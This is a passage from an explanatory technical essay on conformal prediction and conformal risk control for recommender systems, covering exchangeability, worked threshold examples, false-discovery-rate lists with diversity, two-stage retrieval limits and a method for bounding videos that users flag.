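# Distribution-free guarantees for recommender systems and what they promise about user outcomes

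## How a held-out sample gives a guarantee about new recommendations

A recommender system is software that chooses a few items from a large catalogue to show a particular person, such as films on a streaming service, products in a shop or posts in a feed. Developers usually judge such a system by its average accuracy on past data, but that average does not guarantee any limit on how often the system will fail future users. Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that can provide such a limit. It works with any finished model and uses a calibration set, which is a sample of labelled cases that the developers kept out of training. The model's errors on this set determine a threshold for which items a list may contain. If new cases resemble the calibration cases in a precise sense, the error rate on new cases will not exceed a limit that the developers chose in advance.

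The method grew out of work by Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators in the late 1990s. *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer, 2nd ed., 2022) gives a book-length account. The theory covers any model that takes an input and returns a guess, so applying it to a recommender means deciding what counts as the input, the guess and the error.

### From a catalogue to a list

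A film service will serve as the running example. When a user opens the app, the system gathers candidate films, and a model gives each one a relevance score for that user. *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025), a survey, describes the common ways to compute this score: matrix factorisation, which infers tastes from the table of who interacted with what, methods that use the content of the items, or a mixture of these. The system sorts the candidates by score, sometimes re-orders the top of the ranking to serve another goal, and shows the user the list. The service then records whether the user watches, rates or skips a film, or leaves. These records become training data for the next model and supply the labels for any guarantee, but they mostly cover only films that the service chose to show.

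A relevance score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean that the user has an 80% chance of liking the film. In many systems, the score is a predicted rating on a scale from 1 to 5. Even when scores lie between 0 and 1, training may have rewarded the model only for ranking items in the right order. *MLPlatt* (2026), which proposes a way to turn ranking scores into click probabilities, points out that raw ranking scores are meaningful only relative to other scores in the same listing. A score of 0.8 may therefore mean different things for different users.

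Even when a model is trained to output probabilities, they may not match the true likelihood of an interaction, as *Top-Personalized-K Recommendation* (2024) notes. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) found that Plackett–Luce and Mallows models, two popular ways of assigning probabilities to whole orderings, are often poorly calibrated when the set of items is large. That work studied label ranking, where a model orders a given set of labels for each input, rather than recommendation, but the same problem may arise in recommendation because catalogues are also large.

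One remedy is to use held-out data to fit a second model that moves each raw score towards the actual likelihood of a positive response. *Unconstrained Monotonic Calibration of Predictions in Deep Ranking Systems* (2025) describes this approach in general form. The corrected scores are better estimates, but their accuracy depends on how well the second model fits. Conformal prediction leaves the scores unchanged and only sets a cutoff, which requires only counting how often each possible cutoff would have failed on the calibration set.

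### Why a new case can take any rank

The number of failures on old cases is informative about a new case only if the old and new cases are alike, and exchangeability is the precise form of this condition. Suppose a service has n calibration cases, each a user session with a recorded outcome, and one new session whose outcome is still unknown. The n + 1 cases are exchangeable if reordering them never changes their joint distribution. Given the collection of n + 1 cases, every order is then equally likely, so each case is equally likely to be the new one.

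If a service randomly splits one pool of sessions into a calibration set and a test set, the sessions are exchangeable. Independent draws from one fixed distribution, the usual assumption in machine learning, are also exchangeable, but exchangeable variables need not be independent. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives the example of two variables that come out as 0,0 or 1,1 with probability 1/8 each and as 0,1 or 1,0 with probability 3/8 each. They are dependent because knowing the first changes the odds on the second, but they are exchangeable because swapping them leaves their joint distribution the same.

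Cases that share an unknown condition are a more practical example of exchangeability without independence. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) explains that, in general, averaging several distributions, each with independent draws, preserves exchangeability but usually destroys independence. Sessions from a single week with an unusual news event would be an example, provided that the new session also comes from that week.

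A rule that treats all cases alike gives each one a number. If no two numbers are equal, exchangeability makes the new case's number equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1 in increasing order. The probability that it is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration number is therefore exactly k/(n + 1). Ties can only raise this probability. The basic method relies only on this fact, which holds for any data distribution and whether the model producing the numbers is excellent or useless.

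### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction, the most widely used version, turns the rank argument into a procedure. It is named for the split between training and calibration data. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the procedure roughly as follows.

1. Take a trained model and define a nonconformity score, a number that is large when the model's output and the true outcome disagree. For the film service, with relevance scores between 0 and 1, it could be 1 minus the relevance score of the film that the user went on to choose.
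2. Compute this number for each of the n calibration sessions.
3. Choose α, the error rate that the developers will tolerate, and let k be (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The threshold is the k-th smallest calibration number.
4. For a new user, list every film whose nonconformity score is at or below the threshold.

The list contains the right film exactly when that film's nonconformity score does not exceed the threshold. By the rank argument, this happens with probability at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. Statisticians call this probability coverage. If no scores are tied, coverage is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so it is very close to 1 − α when the calibration set is large.

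In an invented example, a service sets α at 0.2 and has nine calibration sessions, with nonconformity scores of 0.05, 0.11, 0.16, 0.22, 0.30, 0.38, 0.47, 0.61 and 0.90. Here k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth score, 0.61, and a film needs a relevance score of at least 0.39 to get on the list. For a new user, the five films in the catalogue have relevance scores of 0.82, 0.55, 0.41, 0.33 and 0.12, so the list consists of the first three. With probability at least 80%, this procedure gives a new user a list that includes the film they would choose. The threshold covers eight of the nine calibration scores, or 89%, because the calculation also counts the new case, and eight out of ten is 80%.

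With α at 0.05, the same nine sessions are too few, because the formula gives 9.5, which rounds up to 10, and there is no tenth calibration score. The procedure then sets the threshold at infinity and lists the whole catalogue, which satisfies the guarantee but doesn't help the user choose. A poor model can also make the lists long. Angelopoulos and Bates observe that if the scores are random noise, the output is a random sample of the possible answers, just large enough to reach the promised coverage. We can therefore judge the quality of the model by the length of its lists, but not by their coverage.

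*Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction* (Vovk, 2025) reviews a result by Nouretdinov, V'yugin and Gammerman that, for independent, identically distributed data, any method whose prediction sets are valid can be converted into a conformal one with little loss of efficiency. This suggests that no other method could do much better than conformal prediction under the same assumptions. The result concerns conformal prediction in general, and the split version loses some further efficiency because it reserves part of the data for calibration.

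### From a missed item to any bounded loss

Coverage counts every list as either right or wrong, but many of a recommender's errors are partial. For example, a list might include only four of the six films in the catalogue that a user would have liked. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to such errors. A loss is a number that measures the error of one list, and the paper's theorem covers any loss that has an upper bound and never increases as the list becomes more cautious. Losses here run from 0 to 1. The risk is the expected loss on a new case, and α is now the level that the risk must not exceed.

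A single parameter, λ, controls the degree of caution. For the film service a larger λ could mean a lower cut-off on the relevance score and hence a longer list, with the loss defined as the share of the films the user would have liked that the list leaves out. Adding films can never raise that share. Let R(λ) be the mean loss over the n calibration cases when the system uses the setting λ. Conformal risk control picks the smallest λ that satisfies

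n/(n + 1) × R(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The left-hand side is the average loss over all n + 1 cases if the new case has the worst possible loss, 1. Multiplying through by n + 1 shows that the calibration losses may sum to at most (n + 1)α − 1. With n = 99 and α = 0.05, that limit is 100 × 0.05 − 1 = 4, so the service may have four complete failures among its 99 calibration users, or eight half-failures. Simply taking 5% of 99 would have allowed a total loss of 4.95. With 999 calibration users the limit is 49, a mean loss of 4.9%, so the correction soon becomes small.

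With n calibration users, no setting can qualify for a limit α below 1/(n + 1), which is 0.01 for 99 users, because the losses would have to sum to less than zero. The rule then falls back on the most cautious setting available, such as showing the entire catalogue. A service that wants a limit of one in a thousand needs at least 999 calibration cases to get any other result, and with exactly 999 it needs a setting with no calibration loss. The theorem also assumes that the most cautious setting keeps the loss at or below α in every case, since otherwise the fallback could break the guarantee.

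The proof compares the developers' setting, λ̂, with λ*, the smallest setting at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most α. Finding λ* would require knowing the outcome of the new case.

The developers' choice, λ̂, is never less cautious than the observer's, λ*. The developers assumed a loss of 1 for the new case, so any setting that passes their test also passes the observer's, which uses the true and possibly smaller loss. If no setting passes their test, λ̂ is the most cautious setting available. Since the loss never increases with λ, the new case's loss at λ̂ is at most its loss at λ*.

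It remains to bound the loss at λ*. The observer's choice depends on which cases are in the pool and not on their order. By exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 cases in the pool, so its expected loss at λ* equals the pool's average loss at λ*, which is at most α by construction. The expected loss at λ̂ is then at most α as well. (A technical condition, that the loss is right-continuous in λ, ensures that the smallest qualifying setting itself meets the limit.)

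The guarantee relies on monotonicity when comparing λ̂ with λ*. Without monotonicity, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to 1 whatever α the developers chose. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) develops other guarantees for such cases. Split conformal prediction is the special case in which the loss is 1 when the right film is missing and 0 otherwise. In the example with nine sessions and α = 0.2, the losses may sum to at most 10 × 0.2 − 1 = 1, so one miss in nine is allowed and the threshold is again 0.61.

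Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, for independent, identically distributed cases and a loss that meets a continuity condition, the risk is at least α − 2/(n + 1), so the rule leaves at most 2/(n + 1) of the allowed risk unused. With 99 calibration users and α = 0.05, the risk therefore lies between 0.03 and 0.05. In their experiments on images, the average risk was closer to the limit than this bound requires. With 1,000 calibration images of gut polyps and a limit of 0.1 on the share of polyp pixels that the model misses, the average risk over 1,000 random splits of the data was 0.0987, with a standard deviation of 0.0114. With 4,000 photographs and a limit of 0.1 on the share of depicted object types that the model misses, it was 0.0996, with a standard deviation of 0.0052.

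The slack between the actual risk and the limit is larger on small samples. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (Bai and Ramdas, 2026) shows how to recover some of it. The procedure calculates how far the standard rule would fall below the risk limit on each hypothetical completed sample, then redistributes that amount among the n + 1 cases. It is valid under the same exchangeability assumption and never more cautious than the standard rule. In an image classification test with 50 calibration cases and a limit of 15%, the standard rule reached an average risk of 14.21%. Applying the correction repeatedly raised this to 14.95% and reduced the average prediction set from 10.77 labels to 8.92. A recommender could similarly show a shorter list under the same guarantee, but this would require more computation.

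### A limit on average and a limit with high probability

The expected loss in the theorem is an average over random draws of both the calibration set and the new case. In practice, a service has one calibration set and the threshold computed from it. The true risk at that threshold may exceed α, as long as lower risks from other possible calibration sets keep the average at or below α.

For split conformal prediction, the size of this effect is known exactly when scores are continuous and cases are independent. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that coverage given the calibration set then follows a Beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − l and l, where l is (n + 1)α rounded down. In the nine-session example, this is a Beta(8, 2) distribution. Its mean is 0.8, the guaranteed level, but there is about a 44% chance that the threshold covers less than 80% of new users and about a 20% chance that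 it covers less than 70%. A larger calibration set narrows the spread. With 1,000 cases and α = 0.1, coverage typically falls between 0.88 and 0.92, and Angelopoulos and Bates consider a set of about that size sufficient for most purposes.

For a general loss, the bound on the expectation alone only weakly limits the risk from a single calibration. If the risk averages at most 0.05 over calibration sets, the risk at the chosen threshold could still be 0.10 or more with probability up to one half, by Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity is at least twice its mean at most half the time). In practice, this probability will be far lower when n is large, but the theorem does not guarantee that.

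A high-probability guarantee closes this gap by adding a second number, the failure probability δ. Except with probability δ over the draw of the calibration set, the true risk at the chosen threshold is at most α. Learn then Test, a method that selects thresholds by hypothesis tests, gives guarantees of this form. They require more data or a more cautious threshold. Suppose there are 999 calibration users, α = 0.05, δ = 0.1 and one setting fixed in advance. Under Hoeffding's inequality, the simplest of the bounds that Angelopoulos and Bates offer for this purpose, the setting passes only if its mean calibration loss is at most about 1.6%, compared with 4.9% under conformal risk control. With 99 users, even a setting with no calibration errors fails. Sharper bounds reduce the difference considerably.

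The right form of guarantee depends on how often the service calibrates. A team that draws fresh calibration data and sets a new threshold every night will see its losses average out over many draws, so a limit on expected risk describes its position fairly well. If a team calibrates once and then runs the system for a year, it has only one draw, and a regulator or auditor would have good reason to ask for the form that specifies δ.

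### What "distribution-free" leaves assumed

"Distribution-free" here means that the guarantee holds for every data distribution. In their textbook, Angelopoulos and colleagues contrast this with most of nonparametric statistics, which doesn't assume a specific formula for the distribution but still relies on regularity conditions such as smoothness. Conformal methods require neither such conditions nor a model that is close to the truth. Their guarantee is also finite-sample, meaning it holds for the actual sample size, not only in the limit as the sample grows.

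The guarantee still assumes exchangeability, and a service's routine decisions about data can determine whether that assumption holds. If calibration sessions leak into the training data, the model will fit them more closely than it can fit new ones. Their losses will be too low, and the new case will no longer be equally likely to take any rank. The same problem arises if the service chooses the nonconformity score, or the family of lists indexed by λ, after seeing how the candidates perform on the calibration set. A calibration set of users who leave ratings is exchangeable with further users who leave ratings, but not necessarily with everyone else. Similarly, a calibration set from last month's log may not be exchangeable with next month's traffic, and the method does not ensure that it is.

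The guarantee is also only as good as the loss, because the theorem bounds the expected value of whatever number the developers compute from their records, even a badly chosen one. The expectation covers all users together. If a thousand new sessions are all exchangeable with the calibration set, their expected average loss is at most α, but the loss could still be near zero for most of them and high for a few.

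## Guaranteeing that a list contains the right items or mostly good ones

A recommendation list can leave out items the user wanted or include items that are of no use to them. Researchers can now put a proven limit on either error, and the practical case for doing so is strong. A service can keep its existing model, since calibration only sets a threshold. Anyone with fresh labelled data can check whether the limit holds, which they can't do for a general claim to show "relevant" items. With a limit in place, developers can also pursue other goals, such as variety, without guessing how much quality they are giving up.

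### Including the item that the user wants

Kagita, Pujari and colleagues (2017), in *Conformal recommender system*, were among the first to attach a confidence level to a whole set of recommendations. They compared their method with 12 other algorithms on 10 datasets. Other early work dealt with single predictions. For example, Himabindu, Padmanabhan and Pujari (2018), in *Conformal matrix factorization based recommender system*, attached a confidence measure to each predicted rating. Intervals for individual ratings don't easily combine into a statement about the list a user sees.

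The 2017 method calibrates on a single user's history. It uses precedence mining, which counts how often people consumed one item before another and scores how likely a history is to lead to a given item. Suppose a user watched 12 films and then one more, film L. To decide whether a candidate film belongs in the set, the method adds it to the 12, leaves out each of the 13 films in turn, and scores film L from the remaining 12. If the score is highest when the candidate is left out, the candidate fits the history badly, because including it makes the user's actual choice look less likely. The candidate's p-value is the share of the 13 films whose removal gives a score at least as high as removing the candidate does. The candidate enters the set if its p-value is greater than α.

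When a user has several later films, each candidate gets several p-values, and the method combines them by taking their maximum or median. The maximum is safer because, in general, the median of several valid p-values can be α or lower with probability up to 2α, so using it may double the error rate.

Leaving out every film for every candidate is slow. *Inductive Conformal Recommender System* (Kagita, Pujari and colleagues, 2021) speeds this up by applying split conformal prediction within each user's history. The older part of the history is the training data, and the newer part is the calibration set. Each calibration item and each candidate needs only one score. A candidate's p-value is the share of the calibration items, counting the candidate itself, that score no higher than the candidate.

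Kagita and colleagues prove that the set will omit the next item the user consumes with probability at most α. Their abstract calls this a limit on "the probability of making a wrong recommendation", which is easy to misread because the proof does not limit how many items in the set the user would never choose.

Because the calibration data come from one person, the guarantee applies to that person's next choice, but it requires a long history. With l calibration items, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(l + 1), so at α = 0.05 a user needs at least 19 calibration items before the method can exclude anything. Kagita and colleagues used 30% of each profile for calibration in their experiments, so a user would need 64 recorded items to get a useful set at the 5% level.

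The proof also assumes that the newer items and the next one are independent draws from one distribution in how they relate to the older history. This assumption conflicts somewhat with the model, because precedence mining relies on people consuming things in order. The paper's example is that someone who has seen the first *Godfather* film is more likely to watch the second. If a user is working through a series, or their tastes are changing, their next choice may relate to the older history differently than their recent choices did.

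Kagita and colleagues tested the limit on seven datasets with between 1,820 and 280,000 users, averaging results over 500 randomly selected instances. The error rate rose in proportion to α and stayed within it. They set the rating threshold to zero, so a film counted as correct even if the user had rated it very poorly. The experiment therefore shows that the sets usually contained what people went on to watch and rate, whether or not they liked it.

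Later work has used the same kind of coverage for other purposes. *Confidence-aware Fine-tuning of Sequential Recommendation Systems via Conformal Prediction* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the size of the set as a training signal, so that the model learns to produce smaller sets. Because the calibration data then influence the model, a service that wanted the guarantee itself would need another held-out sample. *Distribution-informed Efficient Conformal Prediction for Full Ranking* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives each item a set of possible ranks that contains its true rank with probability at least 1 − α. These sets are up to 36% smaller than those of an earlier method. They show how uncertain an item's position is, but they do not limit the errors in a list.

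### Limits at both stages of a large system

A large service rarely runs its best model on its whole catalogue, because that would take too much computation. Instead, a retrieval model that needs less computation picks candidates, and a more powerful ranking model selects from them. If the retrieval model drops a good item, the ranking model can't select it. Xu, Ying and colleagues (2025) set a separate limit for each stage in *Two-stage Risk Control with Application to Ranked Retrieval*.

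The setting is a search engine, where each document has a relevance grade for each query. The retrieval loss is the share of relevant documents that the retrieval model drops. The ranking loss is a weighted share of missed documents that counts only those above a chosen relevance grade and gives more weight to the most relevant ones. When these documents are sorted from most to least relevant, the one in position j has a weight proportional to 1/log(j + 1). With three such documents, missing only the first gives a loss of 0.47, and missing only the third gives 0.23.

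Despite its name, the ranking loss depends only on which documents are in the final list, not on the order in which the system displays them. A system could put the best document at the bottom of a long list and still have a loss of zero.

Xu and colleagues offer three ways to choose the two thresholds. The first extends conformal risk control, which limits the expected loss on a new case. The limit on retrieval loss holds at any sample size, but the limit on ranking loss holds only as the calibration set grows toward infinity, because the ranking threshold depends on a retrieval threshold chosen from the same data. A second version uses separate calibration data for each stage, so both limits hold for finite samples, but developers must know in advance a retrieval threshold that always leaves the ranking limit achievable. Xu and colleagues had to estimate this threshold from calibration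 data in their experiments, so the formal guarantee does not strictly cover those runs. The third option, Learn then Test, keeps both risks within their limits with probability at least 1 − δ.

The table gives average results over ten repetitions on MSLR-Web, a public dataset of search queries, with both limits set at 0.10. In each case, the experimenters chose the pair of thresholds that gave the shortest final lists among those that passed.

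| Method | Retrieval loss | Ranking loss | Documents in final list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control in two stages | 0.007 | 0.098 | 67.9 |
| The same with separate calibration data | 0.099 | 0.097 | 77.4 |
| Learn then Test | 0.0003 | 0.077 | 70.3 |

The retrieval loss in the top row is far below its limit because retrieving more candidates allows a stricter ranking threshold, which shortens the final list. When Xu and colleagues raised the ranking limit to 0.20, the same method had an average ranking loss of 0.2006 on this dataset and 0.2014 on a Yahoo dataset. They attribute these slight excesses over the limit to approximation error and the guarantee's reliance on large samples.

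The final lists are long, with about 68 documents on MSLR-Web and 27 on the Yahoo data. The measured precision, the share of listed documents that were relevant enough, was about 0.75 on MSLR-Web and 0.94 on Yahoo. The method does not guarantee this precision, because both of its limits are on missed documents.

### Missed items and bad items

A recommender can meet any limit on missed items by showing the whole catalogue, and any limit on bad items by showing nothing. List length therefore shows how good the model is. A good model produces short lists under a limit on missed items and long lists under a limit on bad items.

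Suppose the film service's model ranks five films, and the user would like only the ones in positions 1 and 4. A list of the top four includes both, but half of it is bad. A list with only the top film has nothing bad in it, but it misses half of what the user would like. With this model, no threshold can bring both errors to zero. A better model would put the two films in positions 1 and 2, and a list of two would then satisfy both limits.

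Which limit to use depends on what the user is doing. Omissions matter most to someone searching for a particular document, or to a doctor looking for every treatment that might suit a patient. Someone choosing a film needs only a few good suggestions and will not notice the other good films left out. For most recommendation feeds, a limit on bad items seems closer to what users care about.

A guarantee on the share of bad items is also harder to prove, because conformal risk control needs a loss that never increases as the list grows, and this share can rise or fall. In the example, two of the top three films are bad, or 67%, and adding the fourth reduces the share to 50%. *Learn then Test* doesn't require a loss that never increases. It extended earlier calibration methods to a more general notion of error by treating the choice of threshold as testing many hypotheses at once, according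 to *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022).

### Scores, lists and false discoveries

Angelopoulos, Krauth and colleagues (2023), in *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees*, used this approach to keep most of a list good. They start with a ranking model that estimates, for any two candidate items, the probability that one is better than the other. An item's score is the average of its probabilities of being better than each of the other candidates. If the model gives film A a 90% chance of being better than film B, 80% for C and 70% for D, then A's score is 0.8. If these probabilities were correct, the score would be the expected share of the other films that A is better than, but the guarantee does not require them to be correct.

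The list contains every item whose score is at least λ, so raising λ makes the list shorter. The length also varies by query. When the model can clearly separate good candidates from bad ones, the scores spread out and several items may pass a high cutoff. Otherwise, most scores lie near 0.5 and the list is short or empty, so a short list is a sign that the model is unsure.

An item counts as good if it is among the top m candidates in the true ranking, where the developers choose m. In the experiments, m is 20% of the candidates. The loss is the false discovery proportion, the fraction of listed items outside the top m. An empty list has a loss of zero. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected false discovery proportion over new queries.

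The preprint by Angelopoulos, Krauth and colleagues (2022) has a misprint in its introductory formula for the FDR. The formula counts the listed items inside the good set, so it would measure the share of good items. The published version counts the items outside the good set, and both versions define the FDR correctly in the methods section.

The FDR gives every query equal weight regardless of list length, and it counts an empty list as zero, which can hide poor performance. Suppose the limit is 30% and the service returns nothing for 40% of queries. The lists that users see could then average 50% bad items, since 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. To limit the average for those lists alone, the service would have to count only non-empty lists, and the guarantee would need a different loss. Filling the empty spaces with other items would not help, because the limit does not cover items below the cutoff.

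### Choosing the cutoff by a sequence of tests

To choose λ, Angelopoulos and colleagues consider the values 0.99, 0.98 and so on down to 0.01. For each value, they test the hypothesis that the FDR is above α. A cutoff qualifies only if the calibration data allow them to reject that hypothesis. With n independent calibration queries from one distribution, Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple test. The cutoff passes if

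mean false discovery proportion + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) < α.

The square-root term is a safety margin large enough that a cutoff whose true FDR is above α passes with probability at most δ. It depends only on δ and the sample size, so developers can calculate it before seeing any results.

In both of the paper's main experiments, δ is 0.1. With 8,000 calibration queries, the margin is √(2.303/16,000), or about 0.012, so the calibration mean must be below 0.288 for α = 0.30. With 1,500 queries, the margin is about 0.028, so the mean must be below 0.472 for α = 0.50. These margins are small compared with the limits, but they would matter more for a strict limit, such as α = 0.05, where the mean would have to be below 0.022 with 1,500 queries.

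If each of up to 99 tests has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a bad cutoff, the chance that at least one does so could be much higher. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to run each test at δ/99 instead of δ, which would increase the margins from 0.012 to 0.021 and from 0.028 to 0.048.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids the increase by fixing the order of the tests in advance. The procedure starts with the highest cutoff, moves down one step after each pass, and stops at the first failure. It then uses the last cutoff that passed. The procedure can select a cutoff whose true FDR is above α only if the first such cutoff in the sequence passes its test. The position of that first cutoff depends on the model and the population of queries, not on the calibration sample, so it passes with probability at most δ. The error probability of the entire sequence is therefore also at most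 δ.

The argument works for any order fixed in advance, but the order affects how useful the result is. It makes sense to start with high cutoffs, which should pass easily because they give very short lists, many of them empty. But since the FDR is not monotone, the procedure might fail at one cutoff and never reach a lower one that would have passed. This could happen if the model's most confident choices were often wrong. *Learn then Test* (2021) offers a variant that starts from several points in the sequence and divides δ among them. With 20 starting points and 8,000 queries, the margin would be about 0.018, still smaller than with a Bonferroni correction for all 99 cutoffs.

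The paper's pseudocode for this procedure seems to have another misprint, which remains in the published version. The code initially sets the estimated FDR to 1 and repeats the main loop only while the estimate is at most α, so the loop never runs for any α below 1. The code then returns a cutoff slightly above 1, which no score can reach, so every list is empty and the FDR limit is still satisfied. Starting the estimate at 0 gives the procedure that the text describes.

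### Results on two search datasets

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on data from the Yahoo! Learning to Rank challenge and on MS MARCO, a collection of queries from Microsoft's search engine Bing. For each dataset they trained a small neural network with two hidden layers of 16 and 8 units. They split the remaining queries at random into a calibration set for choosing the cutoff and a test set for measuring the FDR. They repeated the split and calibration 100 times with the same trained model.

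| | Yahoo | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|
| Training queries | 13,045 | 10,000 |
| Calibration queries | 8,000 | 1,500 |
| Test queries | 5,045 | 8,500 |
| FDR limit (α) | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Failure probability (δ) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Calibration mean must be below | 0.288 | 0.472 |

On both datasets, the FDR on the test queries was close to the limit and stayed within it as often as the guarantee requires. The method was therefore not very conservative, as expected from the small margins. List lengths varied widely, especially on the Yahoo data.

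A list chosen at random from the candidates would have an expected false discovery proportion of about 0.80, since 80% of the candidates fall outside the top fifth. A limit of 0.30 improves substantially on that. The 0.50 limit on MS MARCO is much weaker. Each query there comes with 100 documents, and on average up to half of those listed may fall outside the best 20. A service with a weak model may have to choose between a high limit and lists that are nearly always empty.

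Angelopoulos and colleagues also checked whether the errors were concentrated in lists of a certain length by sorting the lists into four groups from shortest to longest and calculating the FDR in each. The theorem does not limit the FDR within each group, so this check is useful, but it does not provide a guarantee.

The calibration and test queries came from random splits of the same pool, so the experiments confirm only that the procedure works when its assumptions hold.

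### Adding variety within the limit

A list can be accurate but repetitive. Three search results that give the same advice may all be relevant, but a user would probably prefer one of them to be different. Developers often handle this by training the model on a weighted sum of accuracy and diversity, with weights they must find by trial and error. Angelopoulos and colleagues instead treat quality as a constraint and make the list as diverse as they can within it.

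The procedure measures diversity using embeddings, which are vectors of numbers that represent each item's content. A list is more diverse when its items' vectors are further apart. The service also sets M, the largest number of items it has room to show. The procedure collects all the items above the cutoff. If there are more than M, it removes them one at a time, aiming to drop the item that contributes least to diversity, until M remain. It does not check every combination, so the result may not be the most diverse list available.

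The removal step could easily break a guarantee developers had established for the longer list. Suppose ten items pass the cutoff and three of them are bad. The bad items may well be the most unusual ones, so a list of the three most diverse items could contain only bad ones, which would raise the false discovery proportion from 0.3 to 1. To prevent this, Angelopoulos and colleagues also apply the removal step to the calibration queries and calculate the false discovery proportion of the shortened lists. They then use the tests to choose a cutoff at which the lists users will see satisfy the limit.

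The same applies to any other rule that changes the list, such as one that promotes new releases or limits the number of films from one studio. The guarantee holds only if the developers also apply the rule during calibration, but the rule doesn't have to work as intended. For example, the printed pseudocode for the removal step drops the item whose removal leaves the least diverse list, the opposite of what the text describes. This is presumably a misprint, since diversity increased in the experiments, but a service that used the printed version for both calibration and new queries would still satisfy the FDR limit.

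On the Yahoo data, with an FDR limit of 0.30 and at most three documents per list, the removal step changed 40% of the lists and increased average diversity by 15%, while the FDR stayed within its limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues say they averaged this increase over only the lists that the step changed, so the increase over all lists is probably smaller. The step changes only lists with more than three documents, so the other 60% already had three or fewer. In the paper's example about cooking a potato in a microwave, the model's top three results described very similar methods, while the diversified list included one that finishes the potato in the oven.

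A looser FDR limit lets more items past the cutoff and leaves more room for variety. Developers can plot the diversity they get at each value of α and decide how much quality to give up for it. This is arguably the best practical reason to use the approach, because a product team can interpret both quantities, whereas the weights in a combined training objective have no direct meaning for users. Angelopoulos and colleagues add that the same framework could optimise some other property or set limits on several properties at once.

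### What counts as a good item

The weakest part of the guarantee is its definition of "good". An item counts as good if it is in the top m of the candidates for that query, so the standard depends on the other candidates. Suppose m is 20 and the retrieval stage returns 100 films that the user would dislike. The 20 least bad films still count as good, and a list made up of them has a false discovery proportion of zero. If the user would enjoy all 100 films, 80 of them still count as bad, and the system may show a needlessly short list.

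The paper's introduction defines the FDR in terms of items "of acceptable quality", which suggests an absolute standard. A service could adopt one, for instance by counting a film as good only if the user would give it at least four stars out of five. The proof would still hold, since Learn then Test accepts any loss between 0 and 1. But if the two probabilities for each pair of items add up to 1, the average score is exactly 0.5 for every set of candidates, however good or bad, so a cutoff on these scores cannot detect that a whole set is poor. The cutoff would have to be high for all queries to make up for the errors on those with poor candidates, so users with excellent candidates would get shorter lists. A score that predicts the quality of each item separately would suit an absolute standard better.

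The 20% cutoff also has some odd effects. Human raters graded the Yahoo documents on a five-point scale, so many documents for a query must share the same grade. The cutoff can fall between two documents with the same grade, and then only one of them counts as good. The number m is also rounded down, so a query with fewer than five candidates has no good items, and any non-empty list for it has a false discovery proportion of 1.

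In both datasets, the labels rate how well a document answers a search query. Most recommendations don't respond to a query, and what makes them good is less clear. Angelopoulos and colleagues mention health advice and medical diagnosis as areas where reliable recommendations matter most, but they did not show lists to users or measure what happened to anyone who followed a recommendation. Xu and colleagues' experiments have the same limitation, since they also used search data with relevance grades.

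Labels are harder to obtain for a working recommender than for a search dataset in which raters have graded the candidates. To calculate the share of wanted items that a list misses, a service must know everything in the catalogue that the user would have liked, including items it never showed. Identifying the top m candidates also requires a judgement on all of them. A limit on bad items requires labels only for the items on the list, if each item is judged against an absolute standard. A service that used calibration only to shorten its existing lists could take those labels from its own records, provided that users responded to each item as they would have on the shorter list.

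## Guaranteeing a limit on content that users flag

Many video and social media services have a button to reject a recommendation, such as "Not interested" or "Do not recommend". Each press labels an item that the service showed, and a limit on bad items requires this kind of label. De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, use these flags to limit the average share of unwanted items in a list.

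The approach has several advantages. Users decide what counts as unwanted, so nobody has to define quality for them. The service can calculate the threshold once and store it. The limit would also give the flag button a known effect, which it often lacks today. In data from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform with over 300 million daily users, about 8% of the users studied saw a video again after flagging it. The method can also keep lists at full length, whereas a simple cutoff shortens them.

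### The loss and the threshold

The method uses two scores for each user and video. A filter score determines which videos may appear, and a ranking score determines their order. The two can be the same. The service discards every video with a filter score below λ, ranks the rest, and shows the top k. The loss is the share of the list that the user flags, so one flagged video in a list of 20 gives a loss of 0.05 wherever it appears.

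De Toni and colleagues use conformal risk control to choose λ, taking the smallest threshold that passes its test. They conclude that the expected share of flagged content in a new list is at most α.

They sometimes call α the "desired reduction" in unwanted content, but in the formula it is an upper limit. A limit of 1% would halve the flagged share on a service where it is currently 2%, but would require no change on a service where it is already well below 1%.

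### Replacing videos instead of removing them

A filter that only removes videos may have to remove all of them to meet the limit. De Toni and colleagues prove this with an example of four videos. Video D scores 5, and A, B and C each score 1. The user would flag only D, and α is 0.1. A threshold above 1 removes the three good videos and leaves D. Only a threshold above 5 removes D, which leaves the list empty. The same can happen with any filter score, because the filter removes its highest-scoring video last, even if the user would flag it.

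They fill the gaps with videos that the user has already watched without flagging. On Kuaishou, 2.6% of the videos that users watched were repeats. When users didn't flag a video on either viewing, they watched it for an average of 2.7 seconds the first time and 10.5 seconds the second. But these repeats occurred in ordinary use of the app, and users may be less interested in repeats that a filter inserts to replace something else.

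When users saw a video again that they had not flagged the first time, they flagged it about 0.11% of the time, or roughly once in 900 repeats. That is no lower than the rate at which most users in the study flagged videos in general. Because a repeat is not automatically safe, De Toni and colleagues accept one only if the user watched more than a certain percentage of the video the first time. They assume that the user will never flag such a video later.

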